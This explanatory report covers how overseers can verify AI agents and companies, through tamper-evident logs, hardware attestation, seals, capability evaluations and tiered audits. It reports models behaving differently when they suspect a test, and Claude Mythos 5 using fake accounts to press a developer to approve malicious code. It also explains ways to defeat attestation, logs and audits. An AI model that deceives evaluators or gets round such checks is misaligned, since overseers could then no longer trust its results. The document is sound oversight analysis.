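
### What to add for each adversary

Crashes and full disks mostly threaten a log's completeness. Numbered entries make gaps visible, a copy on another machine survives the loss of the first, and an alert can warn staff when a busy log goes quiet. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) treats methods for making logs unalterable as fairly mature and focuses on whether the record stays complete and fast under real load. A company also has to decide whether an agent should stop when the log stops. Stopping interrupts the work, but if the agent continues, the least recorded period may be the one in which something was going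 wrong. Storage is rarely the obstacle. At 512 bytes an event, an agent system that takes a million actions a day would fill less than 200 gigabytes in a year, though the full text of its work would take much more.

The main added protection against an administrator who can edit the log is to keep it on a separate system. Fox-IT recommends a separate logging server behind a one-way gateway, a device that lets data through in only one direction. Someone who takes over the main system could then send false entries but could not reach the old ones. The logging server needs its own administrators, and the latest root should go to somebody they cannot influence. Logs need the same protection from AI agents. NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). The extra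 staff probably cost more than the equipment. Storage that nobody can edit also preserves mistakes, including personal data that should never have been logged.

If the company is the adversary, at least one witness has to be outside it. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and write-once storage enough for internal audits. Where both sides already accept an auditor, they think an ordinary public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. The company can also delay sending a root while it edits the entries, so the witness should expect roots at fixed times and treat a late one as a warning.

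None of this forces the company to record an embarrassing event. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system does not aim to guarantee a complete log, and that no one can tell from the log that an event was left out within a batch. They suggest using attestation to show that the program through which the agent acts is an unmodified, published version, which would make it harder for actions to bypass the log. A regulator can also specify which events a company must log and how long it must keep the logs, so that a missing log is a violation. The EU's AI Act requires logging but not cryptographic protection of the logs.

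The overseer can also look for a second record kept by someone other than the company, such as an outside tester's notes, a cloud provider's bills or an account of the computing power used. If an outside tester remembers 40 tests and the log shows 37, three tests may never have been logged, which no hash could reveal.

Records of how a company trained a model are much bulkier. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to store a snapshot at every training step but expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. A snapshot of a trillion-parameter model takes about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100,000 steps would fill 200 petabytes, not counting the training data. Hashes of all the snapshots would fit in 3.2 megabytes. They would show whether a snapshot the company kept is the original, but could not restore one it deleted.

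A state can break into the log or order its keeper to cooperate. Witnesses in several countries make it harder to rewrite old entries, because no single government can give orders to all of them. But they cannot stop a company from obeying an order to make new entries false. The state may also want to read the log more than change it, because a complete agent log can contain the whole task, the agent's reasoning and the personal data it retrieved.

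Researchers disagree about whether logs should include an agent's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for developers to record it, including the plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out. They note that reasoning varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that model providers may forbid customers to log it. But without it, investigators lose what is often the best evidence of what an agent was trying to do. A company could store the reasoning separately for a shorter time and put only its hash in the permanent log.

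Encryption allows a similar compromise for the rest of the content. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, each event has its own key, so a company can open three events for an auditor and keep the other 97 in the batch closed. But the company also holds a key for the whole batch, and a government that compels it to hand over that key can read all 100 events. The company can make the content unreadable, and leave the hashes intact, by destroying the batch key before the order arrives, although it is uncertain whether this meets the legal duty to erase personal data. A company that expects such orders might keep customers' conversations for only a few weeks and records of access to signing keys for ten years, since those records contain little about customers.

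## Attestation from remote checks to physical possession

A log or monitor is only as reliable as the program that runs it. Attestation lets an overseer check that program remotely, and Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using it on the software an AI agent acts through. Attestation works well against an administrator who attacks a server over the network, but it is much weaker against someone who can open the server, a limit the chipmakers acknowledge.

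### From a key in the chip to a verified report

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company's server is running the approved version of a monitor. The check depends on a secret key that the manufacturer gave the chip at the factory. NVIDIA fuses such a key into its GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025). The manufacturer also signs a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

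When the server starts, the first code to run comes from memory that software normally cannot rewrite. This code measures the bootloader by calculating its hash, then starts it. The bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system, which can do the same for the monitor. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe this layered design in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document from the body that develops internet standards. Each program must be measured before it starts, because a malicious program that was already running could hide itself.

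The chip also has to protect the measurements from the programs that run later. A common method is to keep a single running value R, which starts at zero. For each new measurement m, the chip replaces R with the hash of the old value and the measurement together:

R_new = H(R_old, m).

After three programs, R is H(H(H(0, m₁), m₂), m₃). Software can add a measurement but cannot set R to a value of its choice, so a malicious bootloader cannot remove its own measurement. Changing any of the programs, or their order, changes the final value.

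The chip then signs R together with a random number from the regulator's computer, which acts as the verifier. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the number, and looks for R on a list of expected values.

Nothing measures the first code that runs or the chip that holds the key, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's assurances about them. Together they are called the root of trust.

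A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an isolated area of a processor. Neither the rest of the machine, including its operating system, nor its administrators should be able to read or change what runs inside. Without a TEE, the verifier has to trust everything that has run since the server started, because any of it could interfere with the monitor later. A TEE lets the verifier request a report on the protected program alone, although the verifier must still trust the processor and its maker.

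AI work also needs GPUs, so NVIDIA's system extends the TEE of an Intel or AMD processor to as many as eight GPUs. Its Blackwell generation also encrypts data passing between them. A program can use the GPUs only after attestation succeeds. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, that offers this protection across a whole rack.

### What a valid report proves

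A valid report proves that a specific key signed a specific measurement after the verifier sent its random number. The overseer has to establish everything else by other means.

| What the overseer wants to know | Does a valid report settle it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Did this key sign this measurement? | Yes | |
| Is the signature recent? | Yes | |
| Has the software stayed the same since it started? | Only in part | Repeated measurement while it runs |
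| Is the software safe? | No | Somebody examining the software |
| Is the key still secret? | No | Control of the chip since manufacture |
| Is the company using other machines? | No | An independent count of machines |

Birkholz and colleagues write that attestation can show a system to be in a good state "for some value of 'good'". An approved monitor may contain an undiscovered bug, or part of it may go unmeasured. If the alert threshold sits in a settings file that the start-up process doesn't measure, an employee can raise the threshold and the server will keep producing the same valid report. The overseer should therefore ask exactly what the measurement covers, including whether it covers settings and model weights.

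The random number shows that the signature is recent, but the chip may have taken the measurement when the server started, perhaps months earlier. An intruder who changes a running program may leave that measurement unchanged. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for continuous attestation, with the results recorded in a tamper-evident log.

If a company owns 10,000 servers, valid reports from 9,000 of them are no evidence about the other 1,000, or about a data centre it has not declared. The overseer needs the total from another source, such as the chipmaker's sales records. Birkholz and colleagues also warn against accepting every genuine device from a given manufacturer. A business that checks laptops before letting them onto its network usually wants to admit only its own, so the verifier can hold a list of those laptops' individual keys.

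The list of expected values needs protection too. If the company writes the list, it can add the hash of a modified monitor, which will then pass. A regulator can prevent this by compiling source code it has reviewed and calculating the hash itself, provided that the same code always compiles to an identical program. The regulator should also run the verifier or choose who does. If it receives only a monthly statement that every server passed, it is relying on the company's word, without any attestation.

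### Misconfigured servers and malicious administrators

Attestation is very good at catching honest mistakes, even when nobody notices or reports them. If a technician installs last year's firmware (the software built into a device) on one server in 5,000, that server's measurement will not match the expected value, and the verifier can refuse to send it any work.

The main difficulty is that harmless changes also fail the check. A routine update produces a new hash, and the server stays locked out until someone adds the new value to the list. If that takes days, staff will be tempted to turn the check off. The check also covers only the machine. When a misconfigured test environment gave Anthropic's models internet access, the servers might still have produced valid reports if the mistake was in the network around them.

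A buyer can also test whether the attestation works. Thiergart and colleagues propose that organisations test a sample of AI accelerators, such as GPUs, before accepting a delivery. Testers would check that the accelerators produce valid reports, reject unsigned firmware and keep the host computer out of protected memory.

TEEs are meant mainly to protect against a malicious administrator. A company that rents cloud servers runs its software on machines that the provider's staff control. Schneier, a security technologist, writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that a TEE separates the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. The administrator can still start and stop the machine but should not be able to read the model's weights or alter the monitor.

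NVIDIA's confidential mode restricts access that administrators normally have. The GPU disables a common debugging connection and limits remote-management tools to basic information about the card's health. It also turns off performance counters, because they could reveal what a program is doing.

The administrator can still cut the power or block the network. NVIDIA excludes such denial of service from its protection, so an overseer should treat a missing report as a failed one. An administrator who controls the verifier's list of expected values can defeat the check without touching the chip, so attestation needs the same separation of powers that NIST recommends for audit systems.

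Chipmakers treat flaws that an administrator could exploit as defects. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes such a flaw in some of its recent processors that could have let an administrator interfere with a protected virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares a physical one with others). AMD issued or scheduled fixes. After a fix like this, the overseer has to remove the old firmware from the list of expected values, or an administrator could reinstall it and still pass attestation.

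Some administrators also have physical access to the servers. A technician who replaces faulty parts has a legitimate reason to open the machine, so for attestation, that technician is more like the machine's owner than a remote administrator.

### When the adversary owns the machine

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers forged attestation reports, and according to Schneier the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all failed. The chipmakers' response matters more to an overseer than the technical details, because it shows what they are prepared to guarantee.

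Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice published on 28 October, covers attacks that use an interposer, a piece of hardware inserted into a server to intercept signals between its parts. Intel had already declared such attacks out of scope and wrote that the new research did not change this. On the same day, AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of its SEV-SNP technology.

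AMD sometimes fixes flaws it has not promised to fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that requires physical access. The company again placed it outside the threat model but released fixes in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. An overseer cannot count on such fixes, since AMD has not committed to providing them in future.

NVIDIA's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur place "basic physical attacks" in scope and "sophisticated" ones outside it. One of their goals is to stop interposers from leaking data or code, including from the connection to memory. But NVIDIA relies on an Intel or AMD processor to protect the data in the server's main memory, and both companies exclude interposers. Someone who read only NVIDIA's paper could easily think the whole server had protection that its processor's maker does not offer. An overseer therefore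 has to read the scope statement for every component and assume the narrowest one applies.

Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that these environments are supposed to address. The makers' position is more reasonable for some customers than for others. A hospital that rents servers from a large cloud provider mainly fears a careless or corrupt employee working remotely. The provider would lose a lot of business if customers caught it opening servers to read their data, and it has guards and cameras to stop its staff from doing so. A TEE that resists only remote attacks therefore removes much of the hospital's risk.

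A regulator that wants evidence about an AI company's own servers is in a different position, because the company has the machines, the technicians and as much time as it wants, and may have a strong motive to tamper. The makers have excluded the case that the regulator cares about. Birkholz and colleagues likewise write that a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but not one that somebody else owns.

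Security equipment has drifted into unsuitable roles before. In *Nuclear safeguards and security* (2005), Johnston, Warner and colleagues, who tested security devices at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describe "mission creep" in electronic tags. Nuclear facilities first used the tags for inventory, which involves no opponent. People then began to treat them as security, although the designers had given little or no thought to attackers. Attestation has a better starting point because its designers did plan for an opponent, but usually not one who owned the building.

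Firms and states with custody of the hardware differ mainly in how much they can spend and whom they can compel. A firm that opens its own servers needs the right skills and a few employees who will keep quiet, though they might later talk to a regulator. A state can draft specialists and make disclosure a crime. In either case, a valid attestation report is weak evidence unless someone else can show that nobody has opened the machine.

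Current AI accelerators do not solve this problem. Thiergart and colleagues found gaps between commercial products and what SL5 requires. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on the TEE in the server's main processor, so a failure there also undermines the GPU. Under the draft, the accelerator should enforce both itself, even when an attacker controls the host computer. Commercial threat models also leave out physical attacks, according to the draft.

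### Before the chip reaches the data centre

Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers can forge attestation evidence if they compromise the process that puts keys into chips, so an intelligence service with access to the chip factory may not need to open a server.

Some manufacturers generate the key outside the chip and copy it in, so anyone who keeps another copy can sign reports in that chip's name. Generating the key inside the chip is safer because the secret part never has to leave. The manufacturer still has to certify the right public key, and an attacker who substitutes their own can get a genuine certificate for it. Encryption can protect keys as they travel through the factory, but the encryption keys then need protection too, and so on. Birkholz and colleagues observe that the process ultimately depends on some physical protection, such as locked doors and limited access.

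A change to the chip's design or manufacture would be worse than a stolen key. According to Thiergart and colleagues, it could create a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism. Attestation would not reveal the backdoor, because the altered hardware would be part of the root of trust.

The draft standard's remedies come from supply-chain security. Buyers should screen the people who develop critical components, examine hardware with X-rays and electrical tests, and avoid depending on one supplier where they can. A company must link its sites through two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers, so that a weakness in one does not expose the traffic. No comparable rule exists for AI accelerators, which would be much harder to duplicate.

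Inspecting chips has the same limits as sampling records. If a state altered ten chips in an order of 10,000 and the buyer examined 100 at random, the buyer would have about a 10 per cent chance of picking an altered one. The buyer would then have to recognise a small alteration among billions of components. If the state altered the design instead, every chip in the sample would have the flaw, and the buyer might have no clean chip for comparison.

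The signature may also become insecure over time. A chip with a built-in key will probably stay in service for years, and if someone breaks the mathematics behind its signatures, the owner may have to replace the hardware.

Rival states have a further problem with the root of trust, because the manufacturer usually answers to one of them. A government that doubts its rival's promises has little reason to accept a certificate from a company the rival can give orders to.

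### Seals and the people who try to defeat them

If a report is worth little once somebody has opened the server, the overseer needs to know whether anybody has. Nuclear inspectors have long used seals for a similar purpose. In *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston (2006) explains that a seal only leaves evidence that someone has been inside, whereas a lock delays an intruder and an alarm calls for help. Johnston considers "tamper-proof" the wrong word for a seal, since one that nobody could disturb would record nothing.

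Warner and Johnston reported in *Chirping Tag and Seal* (2010) that a team that worked at Los Alamos and later Argonne, both US national laboratories, studied 244 seal designs and found it could defeat all of them quickly.

In an earlier round of the research, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco found little relation between a seal's price and its effectiveness (*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, 2002). High-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many simple ones. Small changes to a seal, or to how people used it, often made it far more effective, but users almost never made these changes.

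Seal inspectors also need help. At a conference on seals, Johnston's group asked 72 tamper-detection specialists to identify which food and drug packages had been tampered with, and they did no better than guessing. Consumer packaging is cheaper than the seals on nuclear containers, so the result may not apply to those seals. But Johnston adds that inspectors of modern seals rarely receive a genuine example for comparison, whereas a verifier in an attestation system has a list of expected values.

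Johnston and colleagues think the best remedy is to have people try to defeat a device as an opponent would. They say ordinary security surveys and risk reviews tend to justify whatever is already in place, so they want assessors who hope to find weaknesses. They recommend hackers, tinkerers, loophole finders and critics of the organisation, who seldom get a say in nuclear security. Managers must also accept the findings without denial or retaliation. This may be the hardest part, since the assessors will nearly always find something, often after the organisation has paid for the equipment.

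Testing earlier can reduce that conflict. The IAEA requires a successful vulnerability assessment before it uses a new seal, and a failure at that stage can waste years of development. Brockman, Johnston and colleagues (2010), in *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems*, describe bringing the assessors into the design team as early as possible, an approach that the General Physics Institute in Moscow first suggested in 1998. The designers can then correct a basic weakness while the seal is still a drawing. The IAEA obtained an improved adhesive seal, VOID-3, this way.

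Brockman and colleagues acknowledge that early testing makes development more expensive and delays deployment. It may also make the assessors less independent, because people who helped design a seal have a stake in its success. A second group that had no part in the design should carry out the final test.

Early testing is even more important for chips, because some weaknesses in a finished chip can be corrected only in the next generation, while a manufacturer can change an adhesive label in weeks. The university researchers who reported the 2025 attacks tested processors that Intel and AMD had already sold. Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to give chipmakers their security requirements during the design phase.

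Johnston and colleagues also proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds secret information from the start and erases it as soon as somebody opens the seal. The inspector looks for the secret and takes its absence as a warning. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to remove it. Because the inspector has to report a number that only headquarters can check, the method also exposes an inspector who never visited. The team built a working prototype from less than $8 of parts. By the team's own reasoning, an overseer should still want somebody outside the team to try to defeat the seal before relying on it.

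Seals pose another problem when the overseen party owns the site. Inspectors may have to watch while the facility's own staff attach and remove the seals. Johnston and colleagues found that few seal designs account for a dishonest installer. They call treaty monitoring a "backwards security problem" because the adversary owns the facility and the assets, and the inspectors are outside much of the time.

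### Enclosures, open designs and guarded sites in 2026

One proposal for the top tier is to build tamper protection into the accelerator. Data has to be unencrypted while a chip computes with it, so Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the computing cores and memory as well as the small area that holds the keys. The chip would detect interference and might erase sensitive data in response. If that included the signing key, the chip could no longer produce a valid report.

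This is the least ready of the proposals. The draft leaves the choice of mechanism to each organisation and lists as an open question whether accelerators that meet its requirements will be available in time. Some of the other requirements have at least reached the research stage. With a 2024 design called Ascend-CC, for instance, the user doesn't have to trust the server's main processor. A sealed enclosure would also complicate maintenance, because AI servers need cooling and repairs, and every legitimate opening would require a witness or a new seal.

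Another idea is to use a root of trust with an open design, so that the overseer and the overseen party can each study the complete plans and neither has to rely on the manufacturer's description. Today's AI chips are far from this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 security study of NVIDIA's protection for GPUs, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how the parts fit together before they could test them.

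Opening the design of an entire accelerator would expose its maker's most valuable secrets, so a small separate security chip is more realistic to open up. But the factory may not have followed the plans, even if they are perfect, so the two sides would need to choose finished chips at random and take them apart. This check would have the same limits as any other sample. Other proposals put the measuring device outside the chip, where it is easier to inspect.

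Guarded sites are the closest to ready, because governments have built them for decades. Under the draft SL5 standard, only staff with the highest clearance may enter the protected area without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Interlocking doors stop one person from following another in. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or 15 minutes if it is locked away.

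RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies could build an SL5 facility now with proven technologies. In 2024, RAND had judged that nobody could yet reach that level. The new conclusion applies only to inference, which means running models that are already trained. The facilities would have limited connections to the outside, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry. Training a new model would fit these limits poorly because it involves constant changes to software and much larger flows of data. RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and advises organisations to begin detailed design and prototyping.

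Whether guards can reassure a regulator or a rival state depends on who employs them. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether a company's accreditation of its own site gives meaningful assurance compared with a government's. Guards on the company's payroll can keep a foreign agent away from the servers, but they will let in a technician the company sends to open one.

Guards who answer to the overseer, or to both sides jointly, would solve much of the custody problem. If they control every opening of a server from the day it arrives, the physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models become much harder, and an ordinary attestation report regains much of its value. But the company would have to let people it does not employ into the rooms that hold its model weights, and some of them might work for a government that wants a copy.

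## Evaluations and audits when the subject wants to pass

Even with trusted guards on every server, an overseer would learn only which software the machines run. To find out what a model can do, or whether a company follows its own safety rules, somebody has to test the model or audit the company. Both are difficult even when everyone involved wants an accurate answer.

### Honest mistakes in testing

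Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 hacking exercises. If the exercises are a random selection from all those the testers might have set, the score has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. The model's true success rate could easily be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent. Halving that range takes four times as many exercises, and good ones are expensive to write.

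A run of clean test sessions puts an upper limit on how often a model is likely to misbehave. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of sessions, the probability that n independent test sessions will all be clean is (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n. After 1,000 clean sessions, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the model misbehaves in fewer than 0.3 per cent of sessions like those in the test. A product with a million sessions a day could still have nearly 3,000 bad ones daily.

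A test can also become too easy. Once models solve nearly every task, a slightly better model and a far better one get almost the same score. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI could automate research have saturated in this way, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's own risk assessment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

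Weak elicitation means failing to draw out what a model can do. If a model solves a certain exercise one time in five, ten independent attempts give it an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once. A tester who allows one attempt would report 20 per cent, but an attacker needs only one success. Better instructions or more computing time can make a similar difference. A failure may therefore only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way, although a success does prove that the model can do the task.

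Testers rarely have long to develop better tests. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's September release, it had ten business days of access through an API, the connection ordinary software uses to reach a model. METR used five tasks and called the evaluation preliminary.

The tested model may also differ from the one people use. After a test, developers often train the model further, change its standing instructions or connect it to new tools. Safeguards can also differ from their description. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, which led it to revise an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk. Any assessment that assumed the classifier was fully working was wrong for those months, even though nobody had lied.

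Ordinary mistakes also affect audits of organisations. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR criticised a staff survey used as part of the evidence for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". An outside reader can catch such mistakes with fairly little effort, provided the company hands over the material.

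### When the company prefers one answer

A company that wants a particular result can exploit the random variation in an honest test. Suppose it has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes at least half of a set of 100 exercises, and its new model completes 53 per cent on average. The model will score below 50 by chance about one time in four. If the company runs the test five times, with fresh exercises each time, it has about a 75 per cent chance of getting at least one score below 50. It can then publish that score and skip the safeguards. Because the score is genuine, an auditor who examines only that run will find nothing wrong with it.

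An overseer can prevent this by choosing the exercises or by requiring the company to declare each test before running it. Neither precaution helps if the product itself behaves differently when tested.

### Volkswagen's road tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example. American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test, partly because the steering wheel hardly moved. It turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road.

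In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars in normal driving. The council expected the cars to be clean and hoped to use the results to encourage stricter standards in Europe. The engineers put portable measuring equipment in the cars, drove them around California, and took one to Seattle and back.

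A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed the California regulator's laboratory tests. The study cost well under $100,000.

After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, then recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's engineers tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen did not admit cheating until September 2015, after the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California had threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesel models. The software used to cheat was in about 11 million cars worldwide, and the affair has cost the company more than €30 billion.

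The EPA told carmakers within days that it would add tests under conditions they could not predict. The European Union had been preparing a road test before the scandal and made it compulsory for new models from September 2017. At first, the road test allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, a generous margin that the EU later reduced. Since 2020 the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each one that breaks the rules.

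Regulators had seen the trick before. In 1998, truck engine makers agreed to a US settlement worth about $1 billion because their engines polluted more on the highway than in the official test. West Virginia University developed its portable equipment as a result, but regulators kept approving cars based on laboratory tests.

A road test for AI would measure a model in real use, under conditions the company doesn't choose. This is harder than measuring exhaust. A diesel engine emits nitrogen oxides on every mile, so testing one car for a few weeks was enough, while a model may behave harmfully once in 100,000 sessions. Anyone could also buy a Jetta and test it, but the records of a model's real use belong to the company and its customers. If the company uses a model only internally, there is no public use to measure.

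### What four levels of audit can rule out

In January 2026, researchers proposed a scale for how much an AI audit can establish. Its four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, apply to whole companies as well as single models. Audits at the lower two levels can detect mistakes but will probably miss fraud, and those at the upper two are meant to deal with deliberate deception.

| Level | Evidence | Can detect | Cannot detect | Who audits | Rough cost |
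|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access, a few internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that take skill to elicit; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | One organisation or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper model access, samples of logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; basic security failures | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs | Accredited organisations, with specialist help | $1 million or more |
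| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, a right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception involving collusion or compromised monitoring; tampered hardware | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

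The researchers call their cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult today and AAL-4 to be infeasible for now, so their cost estimate for AAL-4 is a guess. They thought that with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

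Volkswagen would have passed an AAL-1 audit, since auditors at that level largely accept what the company tells them. It might well have passed AAL-2 too. One of the main methods there is to repeat some of the company's own tests, and California's laboratory did that and got the same clean result. AAL-2 auditors also look for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, but they assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 auditor could have read the engine software and the engineers' emails, and would probably have found the scheme there.

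An overseer who receives an audit report should therefore check that its level is high enough for the chosen adversary. AAL-1 and AAL-2 suit honest error. The overseer needs AAL-3 against a firm with a strong reason to cheat, but the researchers say a very sceptical party would not rely on even that level when the stakes are very high. They designed AAL-4 for such parties, and it could be used for agreements between rival states.

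The researchers want each certificate to name the model version and safety settings it depends on, and to lapse or drop a level when any of them changes significantly. For a company that updates its models every few weeks, a yearly certificate would be out of date for most of the year.

### How far METR got at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public test of how much an outsider can establish about an AI company. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models as low. On 20 October, METR gave its opinion of that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

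Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. A company's "low" rating carries little information if the company would have reached it whether or not the risk was low, even if it did the work honestly.

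Limited capability is also a reason that will stop holding as models improve. A month later, Kinniment and colleagues reported that models were improving rapidly at AI research. The abilities this requires overlap with those a model would need to cause a catastrophe unnoticed, though they are not quite the same. An overseer who relied on METR's agreement in October should therefore ask whether it still holds for the next model.

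In an earlier review, in May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but wrote that it would probably have rejected it on the company's evidence alone. METR relied on its own tests and on the fact that nobody had reported the model automating research in any important field since its release. A model that is never released would have no such public record.

Jurkovic and colleagues had one source, Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring, and could not have known that the missing examples showed it to be weaker.

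Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. METR says that the company removed nothing and that no conclusion changed. Still, a reviewer who knows about a veto may write more cautiously from the start, and outsiders cannot measure that effect.

METR soon got much more access, but it couldn't publish much of what it saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert opinion would be useful.

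The deeper access did produce a finding that Anthropic probably didn't welcome. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is some evidence that METR doesn't soften its conclusions to keep its access.

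### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when tested, even if the company is honest with its auditor. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

Suppose testers run 1,000 sessions with a model that suspects a test in 960 of them, and they see no misbehaviour. If they assume that the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, they can put its rate of misbehaviour below 0.3 per cent. But if it always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the other 40 sessions show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. The upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour when unsuspecting is then about 7.5 per cent, 25 times as high.

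The truth is probably between the two. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, or act on the idea. But a model can also suspect a test without writing that it does, and if that happened, even the 40 sessions are unreliable.

In the AISI evaluation that went wrong in August, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive of the models they tested, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they noticed they were being evaluated. Either would produce the same good scores, so repeating the test cannot settle the disagreement.

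Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI supplements fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use. This monitoring is the closest equivalent to Volkswagen's road test, except that OpenAI owns the monitoring tools.

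### Money, secrets and who pays the auditor

The critics' objection to the cost of deep audits is weak for the largest developers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list that includes $500 billion of computing deals by Anthropic. Ten years of audits at $10 million a year would come to 0.02 per cent of that. Demands on senior engineers' time and any release delay probably matter more to a company than the fee. A small developer might be unable to afford the fee, which is one reason to match the level of audit to the risk.

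The objection about secrets is stronger. An auditor with full access is one more person who could leak a model's weights, take a bribe or get hacked. Auditors who work for several rivals could also carry ideas between them without meaning to. METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the same month for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Other industries manage the risk of leaks with "clean rooms", where outsiders can study documents but not take them away, and with contracts that make auditors liable for leaks. An AI company can have auditors work in its offices on monitored computers, or show each auditor only part of the evidence. Auditors also have secrets to protect, because a company that sees their private test questions can train its model on them.

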